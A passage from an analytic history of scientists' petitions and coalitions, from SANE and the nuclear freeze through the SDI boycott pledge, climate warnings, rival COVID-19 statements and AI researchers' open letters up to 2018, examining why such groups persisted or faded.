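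SANE kept an office and survived as an organisation, though by the late 1970s it had only about 4,000 members. It fails most of the other tests of whether a coalition lasted through this period, because its founders had gone and its main subject had changed. Its name, staff and experience proved useful later, when it recovered and merged with the nuclear freeze campaign.

The treaty and the Vietnam War both contributed to this outcome. The treaty removed the demand that Republicans, socialists and Quakers could agree on, and the war then gave them something to argue about. Without the war, SANE might have shrunk quietly, as the atomic scientists' local associations had. If the superpowers had kept testing in the atmosphere, SANE's leaders would have had a stronger reason to put up with one another.

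### Scientists organise again at MIT

The Union of Concerned Scientists emerged while public interest in nuclear weapons was at its lowest. In December 1968 about fifty senior faculty members at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) signed a statement against the misuse of science. They called for a critical examination of government policy on science and technology, and for research to turn from weapons to environmental and social problems. They also opposed a planned system of missiles to shoot down incoming nuclear warheads. On 4 March 1969, staff and students stopped their research for a day to discuss these issues. The Union grew out of this campaign and for a time was also the Federation of American Scientists' Boston chapter.

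The group immediately took up the missile-defence plan. Boyer describes the debate as confined mainly to strategists, a few columnists and a small band of arms-control specialists. Scientists could influence such a debate without a mass movement because few other people understood the technology. The Senate still narrowly approved the plan in August 1969.

In *Organizing Integrity* (1996), the sociologist Kelly Moore argued that American scientists founded so many groups of this kind between 1955 and 1975 because activists wanted to serve the public without damaging the image of science as impartial and united. If a professional society took sides on a war or a weapon, its members would quarrel in public, and outsiders might start to treat scientific findings as political opinions. A separate organisation avoided this by letting its members offer the public expert information on controversial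 subjects while the professional societies stayed out of the dispute.

Commoner's work in St Louis illustrates the approach. A year after helping Pauling draft the petition, he helped found a local committee whose scientists explained what was known about the risks of fallout and left citizens to decide whether testing was worth them. They also collected baby teeth to measure strontium-90, a radioactive substance in fallout. Scientists who supported testing could join this work without contradicting themselves, but they could not consistently sign Pauling's petition.

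A group cannot fully separate information from politics, because someone must choose which facts to publish. If it studies only the dangers of a technology, it will look partisan to the technology's supporters, however accurate its reports are. The founders of the Union of Concerned Scientists had opposed missile defence from the start, so the group did not try to be neutral on policy. It could still remain independent of political parties and base its case on technical evidence that opponents could check.

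Moore's argument explains how these groups kept their credibility better than it explains how they survived. The Federation of American Scientists had also been non-partisan and relied on expertise, yet it was almost dormant by 1969. The Union had the added advantage of finding a new subject early. In 1971 its members published a technical critique of emergency cooling systems in nuclear reactors, and they spent much of the next decade arguing with officials about reactor safety. The Göttingen physicists had promised to promote nuclear power, whereas the dispute over its safety gave the Union a reason to stay organised when few Americans were talking about the bomb.

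## The nuclear freeze and the missile-defence boycott, 1980 to 1993

Americans began to worry about nuclear war again at the end of the 1970s. The Soviet Union was deploying new missiles in Eastern Europe, NATO decided to station new American missiles in Western Europe, and members of the incoming Reagan administration talked freely about fighting a nuclear war. Supporters of a "nuclear freeze" asked both superpowers to stop adding to their arsenals. A few years later, thousands of physicists and engineers promised to refuse government money for research on missile defence.

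### One demand for people with different aims

In 1980 the arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg wrote the "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race". She proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union jointly stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, along with new missiles and aircraft designed mainly to deliver them.

Forsberg's demand left open what should happen after the freeze. Pacifists could support it as a first step towards abolishing nuclear weapons, while believers in deterrence could support it because both sides already had more than enough weapons to deter an attack. Meyer argues in *How to Save the World* that broad movements form around demands simple enough to fit on a placard. He describes a similar mix of supporters in the earlier campaign against missile defences, where some people wanted to preserve deterrence and others saw opposing the defences as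 a step towards ending the arms race.

The freeze was also more specific than the points on which the Emergency Committee of Atomic Scientists had claimed agreement in the 1940s, since a government that built another warhead was plainly not complying. Forsberg had found a demand that was both popular and specific, which is difficult because demands with broad support tend to be vague.

The campaign peaked in 1982. Wittner, in *Nuclear Protest Movements*, reports that nearly a million people attended a rally in New York that June, the largest demonstration in American history until then. In the autumn, voters approved the freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and public support in polls was 70 per cent or more. Major churches, trade unions and the Democratic Party backed it.

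### How Congress and the parties absorbed the freeze

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in 1983 by a comfortable margin, but only after amending it so that a freeze could lapse if the two countries did not then agree on reductions. Members could therefore vote for the freeze without committing themselves to keeping it. The Senate rejected even this weaker version. According to *Disarmament Movements in the United States*, the administration won a series of close votes on the freeze and on money for new weapons between 1983 and 1985, and NATO's deployment went ahead.

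The freeze then became a prominent part of the Democrats' 1984 presidential campaign, but Reagan won the election easily. *Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993) uses the movement to show how American political institutions deal with protest. Power in the United States is divided among many bodies, so some critics can get a hearing fairly easily and people have many places to take part, often ritually. Meyer argues that this fragments a movement and draws parts of it into ordinary politics. He calls the components of this process marginalisation, depoliticisation and institutionalisation.

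The freeze campaign fits this description well. Supporters who wanted results had good reason to lobby Congress and work for candidates, but this tied them to the timetable of bills and elections. They also had to accept amendments to keep wavering politicians on their side. Supporters who wanted disarmament gained little from the weakened resolution, while those who mainly wanted the superpowers to negotiate could soon believe their goal was within reach.

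Reagan helped weaken the movement by changing his tone. He began to say that nobody could win a nuclear war, and by 1985 his administration was in arms talks with the Soviet Union and had held a summit. Meyer thinks the movement declined as the president's rhetoric softened, even though military spending was rising and new missiles were arriving in Europe. In his view, people stop protesting once officials appear able to manage a problem, whether or not they have solved it. *Peace Protest and Policy*, another of his articles, also traces the rise and decline of earlier American antinuclear protests to changes in government policy.

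Disappointment could also explain the decline. Supporters had won state votes, held huge demonstrations and seen a major party adopt their demand, yet Reagan was still president and the weapons were still being built. Membership counts don't show whether people left because the danger seemed smaller or because they had given up. Meyer's explanation would be more convincing if former activists had become less afraid of nuclear war than people who stayed in the movement.

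Either way, the decline started before the superpowers agreed to remove any missiles. In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated a class of missiles, including the Soviet and American ones whose deployment had alarmed Europeans. A freeze in 1982 would have left the Soviet missiles in place, so the treaty went further than Forsberg's demand here. However, the treaty did not stop either country from testing and building other nuclear weapons.

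Wittner gives the protesters some of the credit, because Reagan had made disarmament proposals partly to take support away from them and Gorbachev unexpectedly accepted. Meyer goes further, arguing that the return to arms control gave Gorbachev room for the reforms that eventually ended the Cold War. Both accounts depend heavily on Gorbachev, whom American campaigners could hardly have expected when they started. The protests may have helped produce the proposals without being enough to produce a treaty.

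The freeze movement shrank after the Democrats lost a presidential election, whereas the antiwar movement of 2007 to 2009 lost many Democrats after their party won one. A party's supporters do not necessarily keep protesting after it loses, especially if the winner adopts some of their language.

### The merger with SANE

Pam Solo, a key staff member of the freeze campaign's national organisation, blamed its failure to survive independently partly on poor structure and management. Her book, summarised in Colwell and Bond's *American Peace Movement Organizations* (1994), describes leadership struggles, elitism, bad internal communication and political differences that members could not reconcile. The campaign also offered local groups too many possible activities and too little direction.

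A loose coalition would be expected to meet these difficulties on becoming an organisation. Local groups could all collect signatures for the freeze without agreeing on much else. Once Congress had voted, they had to decide whether to campaign for candidates, oppose particular weapons or try again with the original demand. Hiring more professional staff might not have solved this. Kleidman (1994), who compared the umbrella organisations of major American peace campaigns, argues that professionals usually affect volunteers in several ways at once and can encourage some kinds of volunteering while discouraging others.

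In 1987 the freeze campaign merged with SANE, the group formed in 1957 to oppose nuclear testing. SANE had recovered during the new wave of protest and had an established national office and fund-raising operation, while the freeze campaign had a large network of local activists. The combined organisation called itself SANE/FREEZE until 1993, when it became Peace Action.

The campaign therefore has a successor organisation, Peace Action, but the churches, unions and politicians that had endorsed the freeze did not merge into it. They had their own work and could choose whether to support the next peace campaign. Peace Action inherited activists and donors from a much broader coalition, and its new name no longer tied it to the freeze, the demand that had united that coalition.

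Other peace groups stayed independent, so they were both allies and competitors. In a 1993 study of 1980s peace lobbies, Will Hathaway and Meyer called the groups' way of handling this "cooperative differentiation". The groups presented a united front to the politicians they lobbied, but stressed their differences when appealing to their own supporters, because donors needed a reason to give to one group rather than another.

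Meyer adds that the tension is easier to manage while a movement is growing than when money is scarce. Staggenborg found a similar pattern among abortion-rights groups. By the late 1980s the peace groups were competing for a shrinking pool of supporters.

### Which peace groups died

Colwell and Bond surveyed these groups as the Cold War ended. Their 1988 sample came from a directory of about 7,700 groups, down from 8,800 a year earlier. They selected all 492 eligible groups with annual budgets of at least $30,000 and a random 5 per cent of the rest. Many of the 411 groups that replied came out of the recent surge in protest, with two-thirds of the smaller groups and nearly half of the larger ones founded since 1980.

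The researchers contacted the same groups again in 1992. They confirmed that 57 had closed or stopped doing peace work, and presumed that another 33 were dead because neither telephone calls nor letters reached them. That makes 90 of 411, or 22 per cent. Subtracting the groups still in the 1992 sample from those that replied in 1988 gives separate death rates for larger and smaller groups:

| | Larger groups | Smaller groups |
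|---|---|---|
| Replied in 1988 | 272 | 139 |
| Dead or presumed dead by 1992 | 39 | 51 |
| Death rate | 14% | 37% |
| Median members, 1988 and 1992 | 1,500 and 1,000 | 63 and 45 |
| Median annual spending, 1988 and 1992 | $85,000 and $110,700 | $6,250 and $2,800 |

The overall figure of 22 per cent understates the losses, because larger groups made up most of the sample but only a small part of the movement. Weighting the death rates by the number of groups of each size in the directory gives a combined rate of about 35 per cent in four years. The medians describe different sets of groups in the two years, so typical spending among the larger groups may have risen only because poorer ones had closed or did not reply.

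Some of the 57 confirmed "deaths" were also shifts to other issues. The directory included peace committees within churches and civic organisations, and a church could close its committee and reassign the members to something else. Seven more groups refused to answer in 1992 because they no longer worked on peace or did not consider themselves part of the movement, but Colwell and Bond did not count them as dead.

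Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo (1995) used the surveys to study which traits predicted a group's survival. Colwell and Bond report that small size, lack of legitimacy and "adolescence" were all associated with a higher risk of disbanding. Adolescence means the period after a group's initial enthusiasm and money have run out but before it is well established. Many groups founded during the freeze campaign would have reached that stage just as public interest was falling.

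Small groups tended to disband if they lacked a minimum of organisation and resources. The survival of larger local and regional groups depended more on their legitimacy and activities. National groups did better if they worked on peace broadly and avoided public ties that damaged their reputation.

The advantage of a broad focus fits the history of the Federation of American Scientists, which had found other work when interest in nuclear weapons fell. If a national group campaigned against only one missile, its members would have less reason to pay their dues once the group had won or lost, or the public had forgotten the missile. But Edwards and Marullo only observed existing groups over a few years, and better-run groups may have been more likely both to adopt a broad focus and to survive.

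Among the larger groups that replied in each year, the share with social justice as a major goal rose from 55 to 71 per cent, and the share with the environment as a major goal rose from 21 to 40 per cent. Marullo, Pagnucco and Smith, in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, found that groups moved away from describing the problem, as the freeze campaign had, mainly in terms of the two superpowers. Colwell and Bond report that the same study found broader and more radical explanations, which suited already committed activists better than newcomers. This resembles Taylor's account of a movement in abeyance, whose small core has strong convictions but finds it hard to recruit.

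Peace groups still had wars to oppose. On average, the groups surveyed in 1992 said that the 1991 Gulf War had affected them more than the changes in the Soviet bloc had, and about a third had promoted the national demonstration in Washington against the war. Their losses therefore do not show that people who had supported the freeze thought the world was at peace.

### A promise to refuse the money

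In March 1983 Reagan announced a research programme to develop defences against nuclear missiles. Its official name was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), but critics called it "Star Wars" because some of the proposed weapons would have been in space. In spring 1985 the office running it began recruiting university scientists and publicised the strong interest it had received.

Physicists on two campuses responded with petitions. Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, and David Wright started one at Cornell, and John Kogut and Michael Weissman started the other at the University of Illinois. The organisers later merged the two into a single pledge, whose text the American Physical Society has preserved. Signatories called the programme "ill conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds".

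As with the freeze, scientists could sign and refuse SDI money for any of several reasons. Kogut's *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program* argued that missile defence would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection. The Cornell physicist David Mermin told Physics Today that Congress would see every application for SDI money as a scientific endorsement. He also worried about how so much military money would affect the openness of university research.

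By October 1985 the pledge had reached more than 40 campuses, and a majority of the physics faculty had signed at 12 of them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *A Commendable Stand* (1985). At Illinois, 53 of the 73 physics faculty members signed, and NZPA-Reuter's *Scientists vow to spurn ‘star wars’* reports that 75 per cent of Princeton's did. After a year about 6,500 people had signed, 3,700 of them faculty members and the rest graduate students. The signatories included 57 per cent of the faculty in the country's top 20 physics departments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The total later approached 7,000.

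These numbers probably reflected real opposition among physicists. Physicists could have many reasons not to sign a statement, so petitions might not show the full range of their opinions. To correct for this, the Union of Concerned Scientists paid for a telephone survey of 549 randomly chosen members of the American Physical Society. Physics Today (1986) reports that respondents opposed the programme by nearly two to one. Supporters were less visible, but in November 1985 some participants in a Washington seminar signed a statement in favour of missile-defence research. The Online Ethics Center's *The Strategic Defense Initiative* includes excerpts from the statement.

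The boycott's organisers said they wanted to deny the programme the prestige of leading universities and to persuade Congress and the public to stop supporting it. The boycott could not deprive the programme of researchers, because the Pentagon office received 3,000 unsolicited university proposals in the first months of 1986 and had money for only about 10 per cent of them. James Ionson, the office's chief scientist, also claimed that the vast majority of signatories worked in fields irrelevant to missile defence. Gronlund conceded that many people were still willing to do the work.

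### Whether the signatories kept their promise

Nobody seems to have published a check of the signatories' later grants, so it is unclear how many kept the pledge. If Ionson was right, such a check could be less informative than it seemed. For example, if only 500 of the 6,500 signatories worked in fields the programme wanted to fund, and all 500 took the money, 92 per cent of signatories would still have kept the pledge, most of them without giving anything up. A fair test would include only those who could realistically have received a grant.

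Those scientists would probably have been harder to recruit. Physics Today reported in November 1985 that the Illinois petition had made less headway among engineers than Cornell's had. A Cornell department head estimated that a fifth to a quarter of faculty members had shown some interest in SDI contracts, especially specialists in microwaves, electronic devices and particle beams. A theorist gave up almost nothing by keeping the pledge, while a specialist in particle beams might have given up years of funding.

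No institution enforced the promise either. Some opponents at Cornell first wanted to ban the research from campus but dropped the idea. A university vice-president thought they had realised that judging research on political and moral grounds would be an administrative nightmare and set a dangerous precedent. Signatories could change their minds, although a physicist who took the money after signing would have risked embarrassment in a department where most colleagues had also signed.

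### Promises and demands

A pledge about one's own conduct depends less on other people than a demand on a government does. Freeze supporters needed both the US and Soviet governments to act, and politicians could amend the freeze demand or offer talks instead, whereas a physicist could keep refusing SDI money whatever Congress did. Those who signed the boycott pledge did not have to attend meetings, choose candidates or agree on a next step, so the disagreements that troubled the freeze campaign gave them little reason to break their promise.

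Scientists who lobbied against anti-satellite weapons, by contrast, could not prevent a test by holding firm to their position. In 1983 and 1984 they helped persuade Congress to restrict tests of these weapons. The administration met the formal requirements and, after a judge rejected a lawsuit to stop the test, fired one at a working satellite on 13 September 1985.

A pledge can also exclude people who agree with its purpose. An employee of a weapons laboratory could hardly refuse missile-defence money without risking the job. Scientists and engineers who worked or had worked in government and industrial laboratories instead expressed their concerns in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986), which they could sign without promising to turn down work.

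The drawback of a boycott pledge that each signatory could keep alone was that signatories had no need to stay in touch. They could pass the test of acting in line with the text for years without doing anything together. The freeze campaign lost most of its supporters, but its activists had been running local groups and raising money, so they had an organisation to merge with SANE.

The pledge also lasted only as long as the programme it named. In 1993 the Clinton administration replaced the SDI office with a new one that focused more on defence against shorter-range missiles. Research on missile defence continued, but a signatory could take money from the new office without breaking the pledge as worded. Most of the freeze campaigners, by contrast, stopped calling for a freeze although they had not achieved one.

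The pledge's organisers did not turn their list of signatories into a lasting membership body. Kogut and Weissman stayed in physics. Gronlund and Wright moved into arms-control research and later worked for many years at the Union of Concerned Scientists, where they kept criticising missile defence.

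## Climate and pandemic statements, 1992 to 2026

Environmental scientists have written three "warnings to humanity" since 1992, and most of the damage they described has since worsened. Public health researchers published two rival texts about COVID-19 in October 2020, and governments lifted most of the disputed restrictions within about two years. Each environmental warning drew new signatories. Neither pandemic text had a successor of comparable size, but the researchers who wrote one of them later founded organisations and held public office.

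### A warning that scientists keep reissuing

The physicist Henry Kendall wrote the first warning for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that had grown out of the MIT faculty statement of 1968. *1992 World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Kendall, 1992) declared that human beings and the natural world were on a collision course. It called for action in five areas, including moving away from fossil fuels, reducing poverty and stabilising the world's population.

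The organisers approached members of leading scientific academies in rich and poor countries to demonstrate a consensus between them. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists (1994), more than 1,600 people from 70 countries signed. They included most of the living Nobel laureates in the sciences, yet Peace Magazine's *World scientists' warning to humanity* observed that the media had "virtually ignored" the text. The text called on everyone to help but gave the signatories no organisation to join.

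The second warning came from William Ripple, an ecologist at Oregon State University who had not been part of the original campaign. He heard of the 1992 text only in 2017, while giving a lecture on the loss of large animals. In *A Scientist's Warning Odyssey*, he recalls that the lack of response over 25 years inspired him to write a follow-up. *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017) compared the earlier fears with data collected since 1992. Emissions of ozone-depleting gases had fallen by 68 per cent, but carbon dioxide emissions had risen by 62 per cent and the number of ocean regions with dead zones by 75 per cent.

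A reissue can renew a coalition that nobody has maintained. To keep the 1992 signatories together, an organisation would have had to stay in touch with them for 25 years and settle their disagreements. If it had lost 5 per cent of the 1,700 each year, about 470 would have been left by 2017. Ripple needed only the published text, an anniversary and a way of reaching scientists, so he could do without the original signatories. Two people from the Union of Concerned Scientists, the original organiser, gave him advice, comments or data.

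The lack of progress also made a second warning easier to justify. The second warning could cite the first as evidence that governments had known about the danger and done too little. Campaigners cannot make this argument when the threat they warned about has receded, and would have to persuade people that it had returned.

Ripple repeated the method in 2019 with a paper declaring a climate emergency. The paper appeared in a scientific journal, but Popular Science called it an open letter in *Thousands of scientists from 153 countries plead*. Ripple and his colleagues updated it in 2021 and 2022. A third warning to humanity was in press in 2026. According to its signing form, *Endorse the World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity*, the list of names would go to the United Nations Secretary-General.

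| Text | Early count of signatories | Later count | Sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| First warning, 1992 | 1,575 | About 1,700 | Peace Magazine; Kendall |
| Second warning, 2017 | 15,364 | More than 21,000 | Ripple and colleagues; Ripple |
| Climate emergency, 2019 | More than 11,000 | 15,831 | Popular Science; Alliance of World Scientists |
| Third warning, in press in 2026 | More than 11,500 | Still open | *Endorse the World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity* |

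The jump in signatories between 1992 and 2017 is weak evidence that scientists had become more worried. Kendall's organisers had sought out senior academicians, while scientists in any discipline, including graduate students, can sign Ripple's more recent texts online in a minute. Working out how many people signed more than one statement would require comparing the lists of names, not just the totals. Even then, a missing name could mean that the person had changed their mind, died or never seen the invitation.

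There is more continuity among the authors. Four of the eight people who wrote the second warning were also among the 17 who wrote the third. A small core kept the idea alive, as in a movement in abeyance, although this core formed 25 years after the first signing.

### How the demands changed

Organisers can also change what a text asks for when they reissue it. In 1992 Kendall made population one of his five areas for action, and in 2017 Ripple and his co-authors asked people to limit their own reproduction, ideally to replacement level at most. The third warning, *World scientists’ warning to humanity*, by Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, proposes six "transformations", none of them headed population. It mentions voluntary stabilisation of population growth under social justice as a benefit of better education and access to basic services.

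In a note above Kendall's text, the Union of Concerned Scientists calls elements of its own warning "deeply problematic" and objects that the text centres on population while barely mentioning consumption by the wealthy. The warning therefore fails the first test of lasting, unusually because the organiser rather than a signatory has disowned part of it.

A membership organisation might have had to argue about this change and could have lost members over it. Ripple and his co-authors could write a new text and see who signed. Scientists who still consider population the main problem can decline to sign without resigning from anything, or write their own warning. The Alliance of World Scientists' *Journal Articles Related to Scientists' Warning* lists a 2026 paper, "Scientists' Warning: Population as a Threat to Security", as well as papers on the destruction of rock outcrops and on unnecessary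 bureaucracy.

### The Alliance of World Scientists

Ripple founded the Alliance of World Scientists around the second warning. The alliance reports 27,000 subscribing members from 180 countries. Scientists join by signing one of its articles and can leave an email address if they want occasional news or a chance to collaborate. Ripple is the director, and Christopher Wolf, his regular co-author, is the associate director.

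Most members have therefore done little more than sign and subscribe. In October 2025, more than a year before the planned publication date of the third warning, Ripple emailed them to ask for ideas for it in no more than 200 words (*Help Shape the Third World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity*, 2025). About one in 90 members, 300 in all, replied with suggestions. That is a smaller share than the one in fifty used earlier to illustrate how a petition might yield a working committee. Some members may have read the email and been content to leave the drafting to others.

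A smaller group has done much more. Ripple and colleagues count 61 articles since 2017 in which Alliance members issued warnings on narrower subjects. Unlike most signatories in this history, these members act under a shared name, but they choose their own topics and co-authors and do not have to agree on a common programme.

The Alliance also relies on other people's networks. In summer 2026, Traversari forwarded the invitation to sign the third warning to members of a professional society for conservation biologists (*Sign-on request from Dr. William Ripple*), which suggests that the Alliance's own mailing list is not enough. Ripple's method needs few resources but depends heavily on one energetic organiser, and it is unclear whether anyone would write a fourth warning without him.

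### Scientists for Future and its regional groups

Scientists for Future began with a statement and became a network of local groups within months. In early 2019, schoolchildren in the German-speaking countries were striking for climate protection as Fridays for Future, and politicians were questioning whether they understood the issue. Hagedorn, Loew, Seneviratne and colleagues (2019) replied in *The concerns of the young protesters are justified* that the best available science supported the protesters, and attached a list of 24 facts. About 26,800 scientists and scholars in Germany, Austria and Switzerland signed the statement, including 2,221 from Austria.

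The organisers had not planned a permanent body. In a September 2019 letter to Austrian colleagues, Scientists for Future (2019) explained that its name had at first been only a title for one statement. When outsiders began to send requests, the organisers decided they needed a minimum of organisation to deal with them. They asked scientists who wanted to stay involved to add their names to a new list, so joining the network was a separate decision from signing the statement.

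By December 2019 the German group was raising money for regional activities and a conference. Scientists for Future's *Your donation enables us to act!* says writing the statement "induced and inspired" a network. The German organisation now has a charter, regional and subject groups, and a fundraising association.

The network developed unevenly across countries. In Austria, an existing research body, the Climate Change Centre Austria (CCCA), took on national coordination. In Switzerland, where scientists had helped to write the statement, Scientists for Future's *National S4F Groups* lists a contact person but no known regional groups. People in all three countries had signed the same text, so the difference probably had more to do with who was willing to run a group and whose staff would do the work.

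The founders also had to decide how political to be. Hagedorn and colleagues describe a responsibility both to remain politically neutral and to warn society of danger. Their statement backed a protest movement and recommended carbon pricing, so it took sides on policy. The network is stricter about political parties, and Scientists for Future's *Join the network* forbids using the network's name or logo to advertise for them.

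Climate Matters, a website at the University of Hamburg, found that German media attention to climate change had fallen to an average of 0.9 per cent in the first quarter of 2026. Scientists for Future Mainz, a regional group that traces itself to the 2019 statement, was still writing for the public that year. Its *Klima-Report* (2026) explains what a rise of one or two degrees means by comparing it with turning up the heating at home.

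Austrian scientists organised another appeal, about threats to climate research, with the support of the board of Scientists for Future Austria. CCCA's *1225 Unterschriften für offenen Appell* (2026) gives 1,225 signatories in its headline but 1,125 in the text, about half the number of Austrians who signed in 2019. The network could therefore still help to gather more than a thousand names seven years later, when news coverage had largely shifted to other subjects. The two texts made different demands, so the lower count does not mean that half of the earlier signatories had lost interest.

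### Two texts on COVID-19

In early October 2020, infections were rising again in Europe and North America, and no large vaccine trial had yet reported results. On 4 October, Jay Bhattacharya of Stanford, Sunetra Gupta of Oxford and Martin Kulldorff of Harvard signed the Great Barrington Declaration at the American Institute for Economic Research, a free-market institute in Great Barrington, Massachusetts.

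The three argued that lockdowns were causing serious harm, including missed childhood vaccinations, fewer cancer screenings and worse mental health, and that the working class and the young bore most of it. They proposed "focused protection" because the old were far more likely than the young to die of the disease. People at low risk would live normally and build up immunity through infection. Nursing homes would test staff and visitors frequently, and retired people at home would have their groceries delivered.

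*The Lancet* published the opposing John Snow Memorandum ten days later. Its 31 authors acknowledged that lockdowns had damaged health and the economy, but argued that infections among the young would inevitably spread to the vulnerable, who made up as much as 30 per cent of the population in some regions. They also saw no evidence that infection gave lasting immunity. They wanted governments to suppress the virus with restrictions, testing and contact tracing until vaccines and treatments arrived.

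Both sides could cite later events in their support. Britain approved a vaccine that December, so many people who avoided infection over the winter could soon get protection without falling ill. But infection also gave considerable protection against severe illness, at least for a time, and long school closures set back children's learning. No government carried out focused protection as proposed, so whether it would have worked remains disputed.

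The John Snow Memorandum warned of uncontrolled spread of the virus, while the Great Barrington Declaration warned of harm from the measures against it. Both threats had receded a great deal by the end of 2022, which makes the later histories of the two networks easier to compare.

### After the emergency

Almost 7,000 scientists and health professionals signed the memorandum. Some of its authors organised further statements while the emergency lasted. In December 2020 the physicist Viola Priesemann led a call for European governments to work together to reduce infections. In July 2021 at least five of the memorandum's authors joined a letter in *The Lancet* opposing England's plan to lift its remaining restrictions, and more than a thousand people added their names.

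No lasting organisation came out of the memorandum. Its main demand applied only until vaccines arrived, so most signatories could reasonably consider their part finished. Those who wanted to continue could also do so through other groups. One author, Martin McKee, belonged to Independent SAGE, a British group of scientists that had been commenting on pandemic policy since May 2020. The signatories of Pauling's petition had been in a similar position.

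Rochelle Walensky, who also co-wrote the memorandum, directed the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention under President Biden from January 2021 to mid-2023. She had to set national rules as vaccines and new variants appeared, and many scientists who favoured strict precautions criticised her for relaxing them too early.

The declaration attracted far more names, eventually more than 900,000, because any member of the public could sign. Early checks were so weak that journalists found the fake name "Dr Johnny Bananas" on the list. Most signatories had no professional role in the dispute, and the text included nothing for them to do after signing. The total is therefore poor evidence of how many experts agreed with the declaration or how many supporters stayed active.

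The declaration's authors and organisers founded or joined several successor organisations. In 2021 Jeffrey Tucker, who had worked at the institute where the authors signed it, founded the Brownstone Institute, which is supported by private donors. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff worked with Brownstone, and at the end of 2021 they helped start the Academy for Science and Freedom at Hillsdale College, a conservative college in Michigan. In Britain, Gupta worked with Collateral Global, a charity that studies the harm done by pandemic policies.

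These organisations still had causes to pursue after the lockdowns ended. Emails released in 2021 showed that Francis Collins, then director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), had called the three authors "fringe epidemiologists" days after the declaration and asked for a "devastating" published rebuttal. Bhattacharya and Kulldorff joined a lawsuit accusing the federal government of pressing social media companies to suppress opinions like theirs. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that the plaintiffs lacked standing to sue. By then the network was campaigning about censorship and trust in public health as much as about lockdowns.

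### Whether a party kept the network going

The day after signing the declaration, Bhattacharya, Kulldorff and Gupta met Alex Azar, President Trump's health secretary. In December 2022 Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, appointed Bhattacharya and Kulldorff to a committee on public health. In 2025 Bhattacharya became director of the NIH, the agency Collins had run, and Kulldorff became chair of the federal committee that advises on vaccines.

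These posts gave leading members of the network a reason to continue that did not depend on the original threat. In the earlier rule for when a member leaves, the posts raised *s*, the value of a member's other ties, while *T* was falling. Republican politicians also still had an audience that was angry about the lockdowns, much as abortion-rights groups still had opponents to fight after winning in court.

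It is harder to establish how much Republican patronage narrowed the network's support. The Senate confirmed Bhattacharya by 53 votes to 47, with no Democrat in favour, but many Democrats would have opposed almost anyone Trump chose for the post. Some left-wing scientists who doubted school closures may have kept away from a network with Republican patrons, but a list of signatures would not show this.

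Defenders of the declaration deny that it was partisan. Gupta described her political ideals as left-wing, and before the declaration Kulldorff had made his case in the socialist magazine *Jacobin*. They saw lockdowns as protecting professionals who could work from home at the expense of workers who could not. Sweden had kept its primary schools open under a Social Democratic prime minister. The authors could also say that they met a Republican health secretary because Republicans were in government, and that Collins's reaction shows how little chance they had of a hearing elsewhere.

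This is a good reply to the charge that they wrote the declaration to serve a party, but it does not show what kept the network going afterwards. People can reach a view for non-partisan reasons and still come to depend on the only party that welcomes them. Party patronage is probably not the whole explanation, though, because a Democratic president appointed Walensky and the memorandum's signatories still did not become a lasting network. The declaration's supporters also had donors, organisers and a grievance that lasted beyond the lockdowns.

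## AI researchers' letters, 2015 to 2024

AI researchers began signing joint letters about the risks of their own field in 2015, when few people outside it took much interest. Over the next nine years, AI systems became far more capable, many signatories worked for rival companies, and organisers asked for more specific action. By 2024, some of the 2015 signatories were on opposite sides of a dispute over regulation.

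### A letter that almost anyone could sign

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute held a private conference on the future of AI. *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2015) reports that Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn paid for it. The participants' discussions produced a set of research priorities and a short covering letter. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted just over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the first signatories, and the total later passed 11,000.

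The Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015) recommends research to make AI systems "do what we want them to do". Signatories did not have to accept slower development or new rules. They included Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Elon Musk, the Nvidia chief Jensen Huang, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had long warned that AI could wipe out humanity. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, also signed, and later disagreed sharply about its dangers.

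Within days of the letter, Musk promised the institute $10 million, and that summer it chose 37 research teams to fund. In December Musk and another signatory, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI, partly because they did not want Google, which owned DeepMind, to dominate the field. Founding OpenAI was consistent with the letter, but it put signatories in competition with one another.

In July 2015 the Future of Life Institute helped to organise a letter with a narrower demand, a ban on offensive autonomous weapons "beyond meaningful human control". *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015) reported more than 1,700 signatories from AI and robotics and 11,000 others at the launch. The institute's later count was 2,981 researchers and 17,190 others (Future of Life Institute, 2015), so about 85 per cent of the signatories came from outside the field.

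The institute sought agreement on a longer list of positions in January 2017, at a conference in Asilomar, California. Of the many principles drafted, the organisers kept the 23 that at least 90 per cent of participants supported. One was that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Hassabis, LeCun, Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI endorsed the principles.

Wide approval of each principle did not guarantee wide approval of the whole list. If 90 per cent had accepted each one and their views on different principles were unrelated, only about 9 per cent (0.9²³) would have accepted all 23. The true share was probably much higher, because people who agree on one principle tend to agree on others. Still, knowing that someone had signed gave little indication of what they would do when safety and competition conflicted.

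### A pledge about weapons and Google's broken promise

In 2017 more than a hundred people from AI and robotics, including Musk and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman, appealed to the United Nations about autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute's 2018 pledge went further by asking signatories to make a promise. Signatories said they would hold themselves to a high standard because strong international laws were absent (Fortune, 2018). Google DeepMind signed as an organisation, according to the institute, and Hassabis, Musk and Bengio signed as individuals.

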